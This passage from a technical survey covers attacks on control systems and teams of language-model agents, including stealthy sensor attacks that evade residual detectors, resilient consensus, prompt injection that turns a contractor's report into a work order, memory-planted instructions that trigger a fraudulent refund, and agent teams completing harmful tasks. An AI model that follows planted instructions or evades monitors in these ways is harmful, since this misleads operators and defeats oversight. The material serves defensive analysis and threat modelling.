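The attacker adds a false command of 0.01, then 0.02, then 0.04, and keeps doubling it. The reading is off by 0.01 at the first step and correct after that, because the immediate effect of each false command cancels the delayed effect of the one before. After ten doublings the false command is 10.24 and the reading is still correct. If the delayed effect were half as large as the immediate one, instead of twice as large, the attacker would have to halve the false command at every step to stay hidden, and the attack would die out. Teixeira and colleagues also distinguish processes in which a zero-dynamics attack grows from those in which it dies out.

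The example also shows two weaknesses of the attack. It starts with a small blip, because the process wasn't already on the hidden path when the attacker began. It also can't end without a sharp drop in the reading, because nothing cancels the last delayed effect once the pump reaches its limit.

Pasqualetti and colleagues assume that the process is linear and doesn't change over time, and that the monitor has an exact model of it. They also assume that attackers know the model, know the full state at all times and have unlimited computing power. These strong assumptions suit a guarantee, because if such an attacker has no undetectable attack on a system, a weaker one has none either. They are less suitable for predicting what a typical attacker will achieve. Noise doesn't help the defender, because any undetectable attack on the noise-free system has a counterpart on the noisy one, and attackers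 can also use the noise to hide their attacks.

More sensors help here as well, because each one adds a measurement that the attacker has to keep unchanged. Suppose the only sensor reports the total energy stored in batteries A and B. An attacker makes A deliver 10 kW more than it should and B 10 kW less. After three hours, A has 30 kWh less than the operator believes, but the reported total is still correct. A separate sensor on A would reveal the attack. Pasqualetti and colleagues add that a dynamic monitor may do better than a static one with fewer measurements, so an operator with few sensors might get more from a good model.

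### Four attacks on a set of water tanks

Teixeira and colleagues tried four of these attacks in a laboratory. Two pumps fed four connected water tanks, and a computer controlled them over a wireless network using two sensors. The detector raised an alarm when the residual reached 0.40. The attacker aimed to empty or overflow a tank.

In the denial-of-service attack, the attacker dropped 90% of the packets from both sensors, and the controller reused the last reading it had received. The residual rose but stayed below the threshold, and the water levels barely changed. However, the tanks were at a constant set point, so an old reading was about as good as a new one.

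In the replay attack, the attacker began sending old readings from one sensor at about 90 seconds, then opened a tap and emptied one of the upper tanks. The attacker closed the tap at 180 seconds and kept up the replay until the process had recovered at about 280 seconds, and no alarm sounded. This attacker knew enough about the layout to steal water from a tank that affected only the falsified sensor.

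The zero-dynamics attack began at about 30 seconds and caused a slight rise in the residual. One tank was empty by 55 seconds. The alarm went off only shortly afterwards, when a pump reached its limit and the attack signal no longer matched the process dynamics.

In the bias injection attack, the attacker slowly added a constant error to one sensor and one pump command, starting at about 70 seconds. A tank overflowed at 225 seconds. The attacker then removed the error just as slowly, and the detector never raised an alarm.

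Whether that last attack succeeded depended on the threshold. Teixeira and colleagues proved that a hidden bias can move the process by at most $\sqrt{\lambda^*}\,\delta_\alpha$ once the process has settled. Here $\delta_\alpha$ is the slack between the normal residual and the alarm threshold, and $\lambda^*$ depends on the plant, the controller and the detector. Halving the slack would halve this limit. They chose a slack of 0.25 "for illustration purposes", so the result shows that an attack can make the tank overflow without triggering the alarm, but not that a well-tuned detector would have missed it.

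A tighter threshold, or a method that pools weak signals from many agents, might have caught the bias attack because it left a residual. When an attack contributes exactly zero to the residual, no threshold or pooling method can detect it without new data.

All of this concerns one process with one controller. Teixeira and colleagues also describe a local zero-dynamics attack, which is closer to the case of a compromised agent because the attacker knows and controls only one part of a larger system. The attacker chooses a signal that leaves the local measurements unchanged and cancels that part's influence on its neighbours. The attack then doesn't show up at the neighbours, and the attacker doesn't need a model of them. Teixeira and colleagues did not stage this attack, and not every system allows it, but an attacker who knows only one agent's equipment may still be hard to catch.

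### What a test signal restores

An operator can also use what Pasqualetti and colleagues call an active monitor, which deliberately disturbs the process and checks the response. Suppose the operator secretly moves battery A's set point up or down by 2 kW every minute, in a random pattern. A live meter should follow today's pattern, but a recording from yesterday will follow yesterday's, so it will sometimes be off by 4 kW. Earlier work that Pasqualetti and colleagues cite showed that a signal unknown to the attacker can expose replay in this way.

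A test signal doesn't expose a covert attack. Suppose the operator commands 70 kW from battery A, and the attacker makes it deliver 20 kW extra and subtracts 20 from the reading. When the operator adds 2 as a test, the battery delivers 92 and the operator receives a reading of 72, as expected. The attacker doesn't need to know about the test. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that the same holds for every undetectable attack in their model, because in a linear system the response to the test signal adds to the response to the attack. In the worst case, an active monitor is therefore no better than a passive one.

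A test signal is useful against attackers who can copy data but have no model, and they are probably much more common than attackers who have one. But every nudge moves the battery slightly away from the power level it should deliver. An extra sensor can remove the hidden path if the attacker can't also write to that sensor.

### Consensus under attack

A residual test needs a model that links the readings to one another. The battery controllers are negotiating a set point, and no law of physics determines what a battery should propose. A proposal of 100 kW therefore produces no residual, even if it is deliberately false.

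The batteries' consensus rule is one case of a general weighted average:

$$x_i[t+1] = \sum_{j} w_{ij}\,x_j[t]$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ are positive for the agent itself and its neighbours, zero for all other agents, and add up to one. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) notes that a single agent that never changes its value can pull the whole group to that value, as D did in the battery ring.

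W-MSR (Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced) is a rule for trimming extreme values. The designer picks a number $F$, the maximum number of compromised agents the group should tolerate. In each round, every honest agent receives its neighbours' values and discards the $F$ largest values above its own, or all values above its own if there are fewer than $F$. It does the same with the smallest values below its own, then averages the remaining values with its own.

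Suppose four batteries are all connected to one another. Three uncompromised ones start at 10, 20 and 30 kW, and a compromised fourth always reports 100 kW. The table compares plain averaging of all four values with trimming for $F = 1$.

| Round | Honest values with plain averaging | Honest values with trimming |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 20, 30 | 10, 20, 30 |
| 1 | 40, 40, 40 | 20, 25, 25 |
| 2 | 55, 55, 55 | 23.3, 25, 25 |
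| 3 | 66.25, 66.25, 66.25 | 24.4, 25, 25 |
| Eventually | 100 | 25 |

In the first round of trimming, all three honest batteries discard the 100. The battery at 10 has no neighbour with a lower value to discard, so it averages 10, 20 and 30. The batteries at 20 and 30 also discard the 10, and both average 20 and 30.

The result of 25 is within the range of the honest agents' starting values, but their average is 20. LeBlanc and colleagues proved only that, with at most $F$ compromised neighbours, no honest agent ever leaves the interval between the lowest and highest honest starting values, whatever the network looks like. This is a good guarantee if every value in the interval is safe, but it ensures little about cost or fairness, and the attacker keeps some influence. If the fourth battery constantly reports 0 instead of 100, the others settle at 15. If it reports 30, a plausible value,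 they settle at about 25.8, which is slightly further from the honest average than when it reports 0 or 100.

LeBlanc and colleagues also simulated a network of 14 agents with starting values between 0 and 1, in which the best-connected agent was malicious. The malicious agent drove the others out of that range when they used plain averaging. They reached agreement within the range when they used trimming, although LeBlanc and colleagues say the malicious agent could still have chosen the value they agreed on.

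The guarantee depends on $F$ being right. Suppose two of the four batteries are compromised and report 100, while the honest ones start at 10 and 20. With $F = 1$, each honest battery discards one 100 and keeps the other, so after one round they are at about 43 and 60.

### Which networks can use trimming

The agents must agree as well as stay within the honest range, and trimming can prevent agreement even without an attacker. In the original ring of batteries, A, B, C and D start at 40, 60, 80 and 100, each connected to two neighbours, and all four are honest. With trimming for $F = 1$, B and C always discard both their neighbours' values, so B stays at 60 and C at 80. A drifts up to 60 and D drifts down to 80, leaving the group permanently split into two pairs.

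*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) describes a network of two equal groups in which each agent is connected to everyone in its own group and to exactly one partner in the other. With a thousand agents, an attacker would have to remove 500 to disconnect the network. Yet if the two groups start at different values, every agent discards the value from its one partner outside the group, and no agent's value ever changes. The number of agents whose removal would disconnect a network, which is the usual measure of its strength, is therefore a poor guide to whether trimming works.

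LeBlanc and colleagues replaced it with a property they call robustness. Take any two groups of agents with no members in common. A network is $(r, s)$-robust if at least one of these statements is true for every such pair of groups:

- Every agent in one group has at least $r$ neighbours outside that group.
- Every agent in the other group has at least $r$ neighbours outside that group.
- At least $s$ agents, counted across both groups, have at least $r$ neighbours outside their own group.

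They proved that if at most $F$ agents in a fixed network are malicious, trimming leads the honest agents to agreement exactly when the network is $(F+1, F+1)$-robust. An honest agent can discard up to $F$ values on one side, so it needs at least $F + 1$ neighbours outside its group on that side to ensure some information gets through. At least $F + 1$ agents must have that many outside neighbours, because the attacker might have taken over $F$ of them. The ring fails this condition for $F = 1$, because when A and B form one group and C and D the other, every agent has only one neighbour outside its group. Four batteries that are all connected to one another meet the condition.

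Here, a "malicious" agent may lie but tells every neighbour the same lie, as a radio broadcast would force it to, while a Byzantine agent can tell each neighbour something different. Trimming works against $F$ Byzantine agents if and only if, for any two non-overlapping groups of honest agents, at least one group contains an agent with at least $F + 1$ honest neighbours outside its group. For fully connected networks, the theorems imply that tolerating two malicious agents takes at least five agents in total, while tolerating two Byzantine agents takes at least seven. The larger number is the safer one to plan for when controllers send separate messages over a wired network.

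LeBlanc and colleagues consider an attacker who might compromise up to $F$ neighbours of every honest agent, with no limit on the total number of compromised agents. They show that it is enough if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with at least $2F + 1$ neighbours outside that group. They also describe a network that meets this condition only for $2F$ neighbours and fails.

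Zhang and colleagues proved that deciding whether an arbitrary network has even modest robustness is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network. Building a robust network is much easier. LeBlanc and colleagues show that an operator can start with a small robust network and keep adding agents, as long as each new one receives values from at least $r + s - 1$ existing members. For $F = 1$, this means starting with four fully connected batteries and linking each new battery to any three existing ones. Zhang and colleagues also found that in several common models of random networks, robustness appears at about the same point as ordinary connectivity, so networks that are connected but not robust may be uncommon among those that nobody designed.

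Other algorithms work on less robust networks, but they require agents to know the layout of the whole network or to pass information along several independent routes. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) describes the need for a more robust network as the trade-off for keeping an algorithm easy to compute. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) explores a compromise in which agents still trim extreme values but also use values relayed from beyond their immediate neighbours.

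The basic theorem also assumes that all agents update at the same time. *Resilient Consensus of Second-Order Agent Networks* (2017) extends trimming to agents that update at different times and receive messages late, provided the delays have a limit. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) checked the W-MSR proof by computer and found imprecise wording in the main theorem and several missing steps. The result held once these were repaired, but an engineer who relies on it for safety would do better to start from the checked version.

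Trimming also treats an honest outlier like an attacker. If the fourth battery really is full, proposes 100 and follows the rule, the four still settle at 25, although their true average is 40. *Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) aims to recover the average by detecting misbehaviour and compensating for it. But this kind of detection would still miss a false opening proposal like D's, described earlier, because such a proposal breaks no rule.

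W-MSR also does not alert operators to an attack. An honest battery discards extreme values in every round, whether they come from a compromised neighbour or from one that is fuller than the rest, and the rule does not record which neighbour sent them. The group can run for months at 25 kW with a compromised member. To find that member, someone would have to keep the discarded values and notice that the same battery had sent most of them.

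## Classifying attacks on systems of language-model agents

A compromised battery controller can send A and C a false number, but they can only include it in an average. A language-model agent reads text, which can contain instructions to do anything the agent is able to do. Classifying attacks on such agents therefore means tracing what a piece of text causes as it moves through the team.

### What changes when agents exchange text

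*A Survey on the Unique Security of Autonomous and Collaborative LLM Agents* (2026), a preprint, traces many of these attacks to the mixing of instructions and data. User requests, retrieved documents, web pages and tool outputs all reach the model as natural language through the same channel, and the model cannot reliably tell data from instructions.

In the factory team, a contractor's honest report may say that a cooling pump is vibrating and recommend switching it off. A filter that removed every command would therefore also remove much of what the planner needs.

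Agents should trust some sources more than others. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, gives the usual order, from most to least trusted, as developer, operator, user and environment. The environment includes the web pages, files and tool results an agent reads while it works. Chu argues that most agents trust it far too much, and calls this principal trust inversion. A team of agents can make the problem worse, because the contractor's words appear to come first from an outside document, then from a colleague's summary, and then from the team's own schedule.

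Whoever wrote the text that the third agent acts on can also gain the use of that agent's authority, because the agent acts under its own login. If the order system checks permissions, it correctly finds that the third agent may issue orders. Removing the first agent's permissions would not help, since it never had any.

The survey adds that agents often exchange messages without strong authentication, integrity checks or provenance. Signatures wouldn't help here, because the first agent did write the misleading summary. Defences for numerical consensus don't easily apply either. W-MSR discards the highest and lowest values, but maintenance summaries can't be ordered that way. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* that guarantees based on fixed message formats may not hold for agents that communicate in free text.

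### Following an attack from start to finish

Yang and colleagues describe an attack as a route that starts from the attacker's position, crosses one or more interfaces between agents, and ends in a failure of the whole system.

They distinguish four attacker positions. An external attacker controls content or services outside the system. A user-level attacker works through an interface meant for users. A member attacker controls one or more agents, such as battery controller D. An infrastructure attacker controls a shared component, such as the coordinator, the memory store or the monitoring service.

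The contractor is an external attacker, whose poisoned report crosses four of the six interfaces:

1. Admission: the system accepts the report, because filing reports is part of a contractor's job.
2. Message transfer: the first agent sends the planner a summary. If the summary presents the contractor's request as an ordinary maintenance need, the planner can no longer tell who wanted the pump switched off.
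3. State propagation: the planner writes the shutdown into the shared schedule.
4. Authority transfer and action: the third agent reads the schedule and issues the work order under its own login.

Yang and colleagues describe nearly the same attack path in tests of control-flow hijacking, in which outside content reaches an agent that can write code or send email. Again, each step may look valid until someone traces the request's origin and authority across the whole run.

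The fifth interface, collective commitment, is where several agents' outputs become one decision, such as the batteries' set point. The sixth, detection and intervention, covers checks on the other five. In the factory, one such check could be a rule that holds any order to stop cooling equipment until a person approves it.

Seven kinds of failure can lie at the end of a route. The examples in the table are invented.

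| Failure | Example in the factory |
|---|---|
| Containment: an attacker's influence spreads beyond the agent or context where it entered | A false claim about the pump survives in the schedule after the first agent has lost access to the report. |
| Independence: agents that should give separate evidence depend on one another | Two agents that check the plan rely on the same poisoned manual. |
| Collective decision: an attacker changes a vote, consensus or other group decision | One agent persuades the others to vote for stopping a production line. |
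| Goal: interaction redirects a protected objective beyond an authorized limit | Repeated messages from another agent lead the planner to put output ahead of a safety rule. |
| Confidentiality: protected information reaches someone who shouldn't have it | An outsider combines a parts list with a staff rota and learns when a line will be idle. |
| Authorization: an instruction or permission takes effect outside its original purpose | A contractor's sentence leads to a work order. |
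| Availability: one attacker degrades the service that other agents receive | A message makes each agent that reads it stall and pass it on. |

Some of these failures don't require a false statement. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which truthful reports led a group to a false belief. In the factory, an attacker could forward every genuine report of a pump fault and withhold every report of a successful repair. A checker that tested each message for accuracy would find nothing wrong.

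From the 197 works they reviewed, Yang and colleagues also distilled eight attack paths, which are common combinations of position, interfaces and failure.

| Path | Typical attacker | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Admission and composition of inputs | External, user | Collective decision, authorization |
| Propagation and persistence | External, member | Containment |
| Manipulation of routing or roles | Member, infrastructure | Containment, collective decision, authorization |
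| Coordination and group manipulation | Member | Independence, collective decision |
| Steering through peers or shared state | Member | Goal |
| Leakage between agents | User, member, infrastructure | Confidentiality |
| Delegation and escalation of authority | External, member | Authorization |
| Interference with shared resources or controls | Member, infrastructure | Availability |

The paths overlap, and the poisoned report arguably follows the admission, propagation and delegation paths. Counting incidents by path would therefore have the same problem as counting them by Karnouskos's classes. But recording the full route preserves the order of the steps, which the older schemes lose when an analyst classifies only the final act. Yang and colleagues also describe each system's configuration along eight dimensions, including oversight, which covers who can observe the execution and how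 much of it they can see. An analyst still has to work out what each observer could have noticed at each step.

Yang and colleagues found many studies of propagation and group manipulation, but little direct evidence for steering or for interference with shared resources. They count steering as a security failure only if a study names a protected objective and shows an unauthorized departure from it. Yet their separate audit of benchmarks lists steering among the most commonly tested settings. Many of these tests probably show that one agent can change another's behaviour, but not that the change was an unauthorized departure from a protected objective.

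### Whether the attack needs a team

An attack on a multi-agent system may depend little on how the agents interact. For example, a language model that summarizes reports might obey instructions planted in a report just as readily if it worked alone. Yang and colleagues therefore ask what happens to an attack when the agents no longer interact.

Suppose testers send 100 poisoned reports to the factory team, and it issues 30 unauthorized work orders. They then repeat the test with a single agent that does all three jobs and has the login. If the single agent also issues about 30, the team has inherited a weakness of the model. If it issues 10, interaction between the agents has amplified the weakness. If it issues none, the effect is composition-induced, meaning it appears only when agents or steps combine.

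Composition can also occur in the input, for example if an attacker splits a request between two reports so that neither part does anything alone. Yang and colleagues cite a study of such split prompts that tested the fragments separately and together, which is the right way to check whether the attack depends on combining them.

The fourth possibility is a structural effect, which involves something that exists only among several agents, such as two agents secretly coordinating their votes. Replacing the two agents with one would remove the coordination being tested, so the testers should keep both and vary the relation between them, for instance by closing the channel they use to coordinate.

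These comparisons are hard to run. In the factory test, the single agent holds the login and sees the original report, while no agent in the team has both, so a difference in results might come from the handoffs, the placement of the login or the extra context. Yang and colleagues recommend changing one feature of the system at a time where possible and reporting any others that change with it. They also acknowledge that interaction can make a system safer, although none of their four labels covers that result. Of the 21 benchmark studies for which a single-agent comparison would settle the question, only six included one.

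### How roles, topology and memory change the outcome

Hagag and colleagues compared teams of agents with a single agent. They took harmful tasks from three existing benchmarks: 100 for an agent that operates a web browser, 160 for one that writes code and 44 for one that uses a desktop computer. The attacker was a malicious user who simply asked for the harmful task. Hagag and colleagues kept the tasks fixed and tried 13 configurations, changing how the agents divided the work, who communicated with whom and what each agent could see.

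In a star, an orchestrator splits the job and sends the parts to other agents. In the browser version with four specialists, one agent opens pages, one fills in forms, one scrolls and one clicks. In a chain, each agent passes its output to the next. In a mesh, the agents communicate directly and none is in charge. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks completed when every agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

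| Configuration | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Star with one general executor | 5.0 | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| Star with two specialists | 38.0 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Star with four specialists | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Chain with four specialists | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Mesh with four specialists | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

In the browser, handing the work to one executor halved the rate of harmful completions, while dividing it between two specialists nearly quadrupled the rate. The two-specialist team also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the single agent (95.2% against 92.9%), so a developer who tested only ordinary tasks would have had a reason to choose the more dangerous design.

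No topology was safest everywhere. Of the three four-specialist teams, the star was the riskiest in the browser and the safest for code. Hagag and colleagues suggest that a specialist in a star sees only a small step, such as a click, while every agent in a mesh sees the whole goal and can refuse it. In the coding chain, work passes from design to coding, review and testing, so a harmful request may look like an ordinary specification by the time it reaches the later agents. Consistent with this explanation, the single coding agent refused 84.4% of harmful requests during planning, while the chain refused only 8.1%. Some of the chain's agents refused later, after receiving their part of the job, but not often enough to make up the difference.

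Letting agents see one another's full history had mixed effects. For code, it raised harmful completions from 17.5% to 23.8% in the star and lowered them from 20.6% to 15.0% in the mesh. In the desktop mesh, harmful completions rose from six to eight of 44 tasks (13.6% to 18.2%), which Hagag and colleagues describe as part of the clearest negative effect of memory.

Small differences may also reflect errors in how the outcomes were judged. Language models made the judgements, and two researchers then reviewed suspicious cases. The researchers also spot-checked a tenth of the remaining logs and disagreed with 7% of the judgements in that sample. They corrected the errors they found, but the unchecked logs probably contain more. The gap between 10% and 38% in the browser is too large for such errors to explain.

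The choice of model mattered at least as much as the design. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, completed none of the harmful coding tasks and at most 3% of the browser ones, however the agents divided the work. Qwen3-VL, from Alibaba, completed 9% as a single agent and 40% with two specialists. The GPT-4o figures are therefore a poor guide to the strongest current models, though they may still apply to a factory that runs an older or cheaper one.

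The browser result is an amplified effect in Yang and colleagues' terms, although adding specialists also divided up the tools, so more than one feature changed. The result doesn't show how the factory team would respond to a poisoned report. Hagag and colleagues did not test compromised agents, agents that monitor the others, or instructions hidden in documents.

### Layers and timescales

Chu classifies attacks by the part of the system they target and by how long they take to cause harm. The Layered Attack Surface Model has seven layers:

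- the foundation model and its trained weights
- the agent's reasoning and plans
- memory
- the tools that the agent uses
- coordination with other agents
- the ecosystem of installed packages and outside tool providers
- governance, which includes the logs that people use to hold someone responsible

The first timescale covers attacks that enter and do harm within a single call to the model. The second covers attacks that persist for one session. In the third, an attacker plants something in memory during one session that does harm in a later one. The fourth is not tied to sessions. It includes gradual drift, with no planted content to find, and hidden behaviour that is trained into a model and stays inactive until triggered.

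An example from Chu shows why a classification of attacks should have a separate axis for time. A customer sends a support agent a receipt containing an instruction in microscopic text, and the agent stores it in long-term memory as a rule about refunds. Six weeks later, the agent applies the rule and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. The logs show only a routine ticket in the first session and a routine refund in the second. To connect them, an investigator would need both logs and a record of which memory the agent used. A monitor that starts afresh with each session would miss the connection, even if it had only one agent to watch.

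Chu also argues, with a proof, that a defence at one layer cannot detect an attack at another. The proof assumes that the defence reads only data from its own layer, that the attack enters only at a different layer, and that the two layers share no data. It concludes that the defence receives the same input with or without the attack. But an attack can enter at one layer and change another, as several attacks that Chu describes do. The contractor's report enters through a file-reading tool but changes the messages between the agents, so a monitor at the coordination layer would receive different data. The proof holds if the attack leaves no trace in the layer that the defence reads, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The advice to put controls at several layers is still sensible.

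The grid of seven layers and four timescales also maps existing research. Chu placed 116 papers in it, some in several cells, for a total of 144 entries. Fifteen entries concern coordination between agents, and only four of those are at the two slower timescales. The top three layers at those timescales make up six of the 28 cells (21%) but hold nine of the 144 entries (6.3%).

Chu did all the coding alone and does not claim that any cell count is more accurate than plus or minus one paper. The search also left out most conference talks, vendor advisories and reports by security teams, where industry often publishes first. The shortage of research on slow attacks against teams of agents is probably real, since small errors in the counts wouldn't remove it. Chu's claim that this neglected area contains the most severe threats is less well supported, because slow attacks by definition take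 longer to surface but don't necessarily do more damage.

### OWASP, ATLAS and MAESTRO

Practitioners are more likely to come across a published threat list than an academic scheme. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has three relevant lists that are easy to confuse. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) uses the 2025 edition of the top ten risks for applications built on language models and version 1.0 of *Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations*, which has 15 threats. *MCP-38* (2026) discusses the third and newest list, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2026), whose categories include agent goal hijack, identity and privilege abuse, and unexpected code execution.

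The lists sort attacks by type, so one attack can have several labels. For example, the poisoned report hijacks the planner's goal and then abuses the third agent's privileges. *MCP-38*, which proposes a rival list for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, gives the example of a tool that changes its behaviour after users have come to rely on it. That attack falls under several of the 2026 categories but matches none of them precisely.

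The reverse problem, using one name for different attacks, may be more harmful. Chu notes that "prompt injection" can mean planting false documents in a knowledge base, spreading a malicious message from agent to agent, or adding a computed string of characters that defeats a model's training. The first requires controls on memory, the second on messages and the third on the model. An operator who buys one product against "prompt injection" may be protected from only one of these attacks.

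Claims to cover a list also need checking. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* reports that its test attacks represent 11 of the 25 categories in the two older lists and partly cover three more. It counts a category as represented if a single attack falls under it, a rule that the paper states but marketing material for a product might not.

ATLAS, from the US research organization MITRE, is a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue for attacks on ordinary computer systems. Investigators can use the techniques in ATLAS to describe an attacker's campaign step by step, so it suits an investigation better than a top-ten list does. They would still need a record of the handoffs between agents to explain how a contractor's request became a work order.

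MAESTRO, a threat-modelling framework that the Cloud Security Alliance published in 2025, divides an agent system into seven layers, though not the same seven as Chu's. One of MAESTRO's layers is evaluation and observability, so attacks on the monitoring system form a separate category.

### Scoring the frameworks against 193 threats

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, scored 16 security frameworks on the guidance they give for each of 193 threats in nine categories, including Timing and Monitoring. A score of 1 means minimal guidance, 2 means moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 means a direct and specific remedy.

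Nguyen and colleagues used a language model to identify the threats. They wrote an 86-chapter technical description of agent systems, then prompted the model to look for threats in each part. It produced about 1,700 candidates, which they organized into the 193 main items. They mention validation by "domain experts" in their abstract, but according to their description of the method, one professional with a certification from the chip maker NVIDIA did the initial review.

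The prompts also required the model to explain why each threat differed from the risks of a single AI system. A language model can produce such an explanation for almost anything, and an explanation is much weaker evidence than the comparison Yang and colleagues ask for. One of the monitoring threats involves two agents that use 45% and 52% of their token budgets, the amounts of text they may process. The description adds these figures to put the agents' combined use at 97% of capacity, which makes sense only if both are percentages of one shared budget.

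Other entries are more convincing, such as one in which an attacker splits a malicious sequence of actions between two agents and each agent's dashboard shows only half of it. The list is useful as a source of ideas to check, but a different model or reviewer would probably have produced a total other than 193, and every percentage in the study depends on that total.

The OWASP list for agents ranked highest, scoring at least 2 on 126 of the 193 threats (65.3%). MITRE ATLAS reached 52.8%. Yet according to the abstract, no framework covers a majority of any single category. Both claims can't be true if "coverage" means the same thing in each, because a framework that covered at most half of every category couldn't cover 65.3% of the total.

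The category scores confirm the problem. If a framework scores 2 or more on a share $p$ of the threats in a category, its average there is at most

$$1 + 2p$$

because every covered threat adds at most 2 points to the minimum of 1. OWASP averages 2.16 on the 19 threats to identity and provenance, so $p$ must be at least 0.58. It therefore covers at least 11 of the 19.

According to a caption elsewhere in the study, no category's average score across all 16 frameworks reaches 1.6, the level at which most frameworks would give meaningful coverage. This may be the claim intended in the abstract, but it isn't quite right either. The best category, memory poisoning, averages 1.578, and if every score in it were 1 or 2, about 58% of them would be 2, which is already a majority. A safer conclusion is that specific remedies are rare, since even OWASP earned the top score on only 28 of the 193 threats.

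The Timing and Monitoring category has 12 threats. Its average score across all the frameworks is between 1.34 and 1.54, since Nguyen and colleagues identify two categories with weaker coverage and two with stronger. The highest-scoring framework in this category received 1.83, so it gave at least moderate guidance on between five and ten of the 12 threats.

That framework is a 2023 guide from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Its score comes from general controls for computer systems, and Nguyen and colleagues note that it contains no guidance on prompt injection or the abuse of trust between agents. A factory that followed this guide, the best-scoring document on monitoring, might therefore keep good logs of all three agents but would have to work out for itself how to trace a work order back to a contractor's report.

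## Attack surfaces that recur in factories, power grids and vehicle fleets

A classification helps an operator describe attacks, but not find where on a site they could begin. An attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can put something into a system, take something out of it or alter it. Six kinds of points recur in industrial systems: sensors and actuators, messages between agents, identity and membership, hosts and controllers, shared data and tools, and remote access and suppliers.

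### How tampering with data causes physical damage

In *Taxonomy of Attacks for Agent-Based Smart Grids*, Hu, Pota and Guo (2014) criticized most classifications of attacks on cyber-physical systems for neglecting the tight coupling between the computers and the physical process. Their scheme covers where and when an attack occurs, the direction of information flow, the security feature involved, and the causal link between the cyber and physical events.

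The controller's log can differ depending on whether an attacker changes the data going to the controller or the commands coming from it. Suppose battery B should deliver 70 kW but delivers 90. An attacker may have changed the meter reading on its way to the controller from 70 to 50, so the controller raised its command by 20 kW to make up the false shortfall. The log would then contain the higher command. If the attacker instead changed the command on its way to the battery, the log would still contain the correct one. Hu and colleagues also proposed an attack-detection method based on the physical process, but they support it with a numerical example rather than a trial on a working grid.

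Rahman and Shafae (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Security Vulnerabilities Identification and Classification in Smart Manufacturing*, sort attacks into four groups by whether the attacker acts on the cyber or physical domain and which of the two is harmed. Stealing a design over the network is cyber-to-cyber, and changing a machine's program so that it cuts parts wrongly is cyber-to-physical. Swapping a batch of metal for a weaker alloy would be physical-to-physical. Pointing a heat lamp at a battery's temperature sensor, which fitted none of Owoputi and Ray's origins, clearly fits here as a physical-to-cyber attack.

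Rahman and Shafae also widen the meaning of "vulnerability". The NIST definition they quote covers weaknesses in information systems and in the procedures and controls around them, while they count any exploitable deficiency in a product's life cycle. They look for deficiencies by asking which defences are missing or poorly built, which leads them to five places: a factory's computers and networks, its people, the inspection of finished products, the monitoring of the production process, and the organization's policies. But the resulting list depends on which defences the analyst thinks of. If nobody considers testing the raw metal, the lack of such a test won't be on the list.

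### Sensors and actuators

Measurements travel from the equipment to the agents, and commands travel back. An attacker can alter either one, or leave the data alone and change what the sensor measures. In experiments by Teixeira and colleagues, such an attack made a tank overflow.

Rahman and Shafae describe an attacker who gets past a factory's network defences and alters the shape of a part. Sensors that follow the machining process could still reveal the change if the monitoring was designed with attacks in mind. Inspecting the finished part could also catch it, but Elhabashy and colleagues, whom Rahman and Shafae cite, found that factories may collect inspection data too rarely or check only some of a product's features.

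Infrequent inspection is more likely to miss an attack than an accidental fault. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 parts a day and inspects 20 of them at random. If a worn tool spoils 300 parts, the sample will almost certainly include some of them. An attacker who spoils only ten has about an 82% chance of escaping notice that day. If the attacker changes a feature that nobody measures, such as a cavity inside the part, even inspecting all 1,000 wouldn't help.

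### Messages between agents

Agents send each other proposals, set points, positions and requests. An attacker can change these messages, block them, or take over an agent and send false ones.

Ahmed (2021), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooperative Control Techniques for Secure and Intelligent Operation*, tested such attacks on controllers for a group of microgrids, small grids with their own generation and storage. The controllers ran on single-board computers and used consensus to set a sharing factor, which determines how much power each microgrid contributes. They also reported to a cloud-hosted digital twin, a model of the system kept up to date with live data.

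In one attack, an agent sent its neighbours a sharing factor of 0.95 instead of 0.5, while reporting the correct 0.5 to the cloud. This disturbed the consensus for about 35 control steps, until the neighbours isolated the agent. In another, the controller at the connection to the main grid requested 40% more power, but the attacker blocked the request by corrupting the link. The microgrids would have kept supplying too little power if the twin hadn't taken over and sent the new target, even though no agent received a false value. Ahmed wrote the false values into the controllers' own code, so the experiments show what a compromised agent can do to the others but not how hard it is to compromise one.

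A later review gives a very different account of this work. Coulibaly and Hamlich (2026), in *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance*, divide attacks on digital twins run by agents into four groups:

- attacks on data integrity, such as false sensor readings
- attacks on availability, such as flooding the server that distributes messages
- model extraction, in which an attacker reconstructs a proprietary model by querying it repeatedly
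- lateral movement, in which an attacker uses a compromised agent to get into the rest of the factory network

As an example of the first group, they write that Saad and colleagues fed their microgrid false frequency measurements, which made it shed load (disconnect customers) unnecessarily. But the paper they cite, *On the Implementation of IoT-Based Digital Twin for Networked Microgrids Resiliency* (2020), reports in its abstract that the twin mitigated both coordinated false data injection and denial of service. Ahmed, who published that paper under the name Saad, describes the attacks in the dissertation as false sharing factors and blocked messages, and mentions neither false frequency measurements nor load shedding. The four groups are still a reasonable list, but this example does not show that false readings have made a microgrid disconnect its customers.

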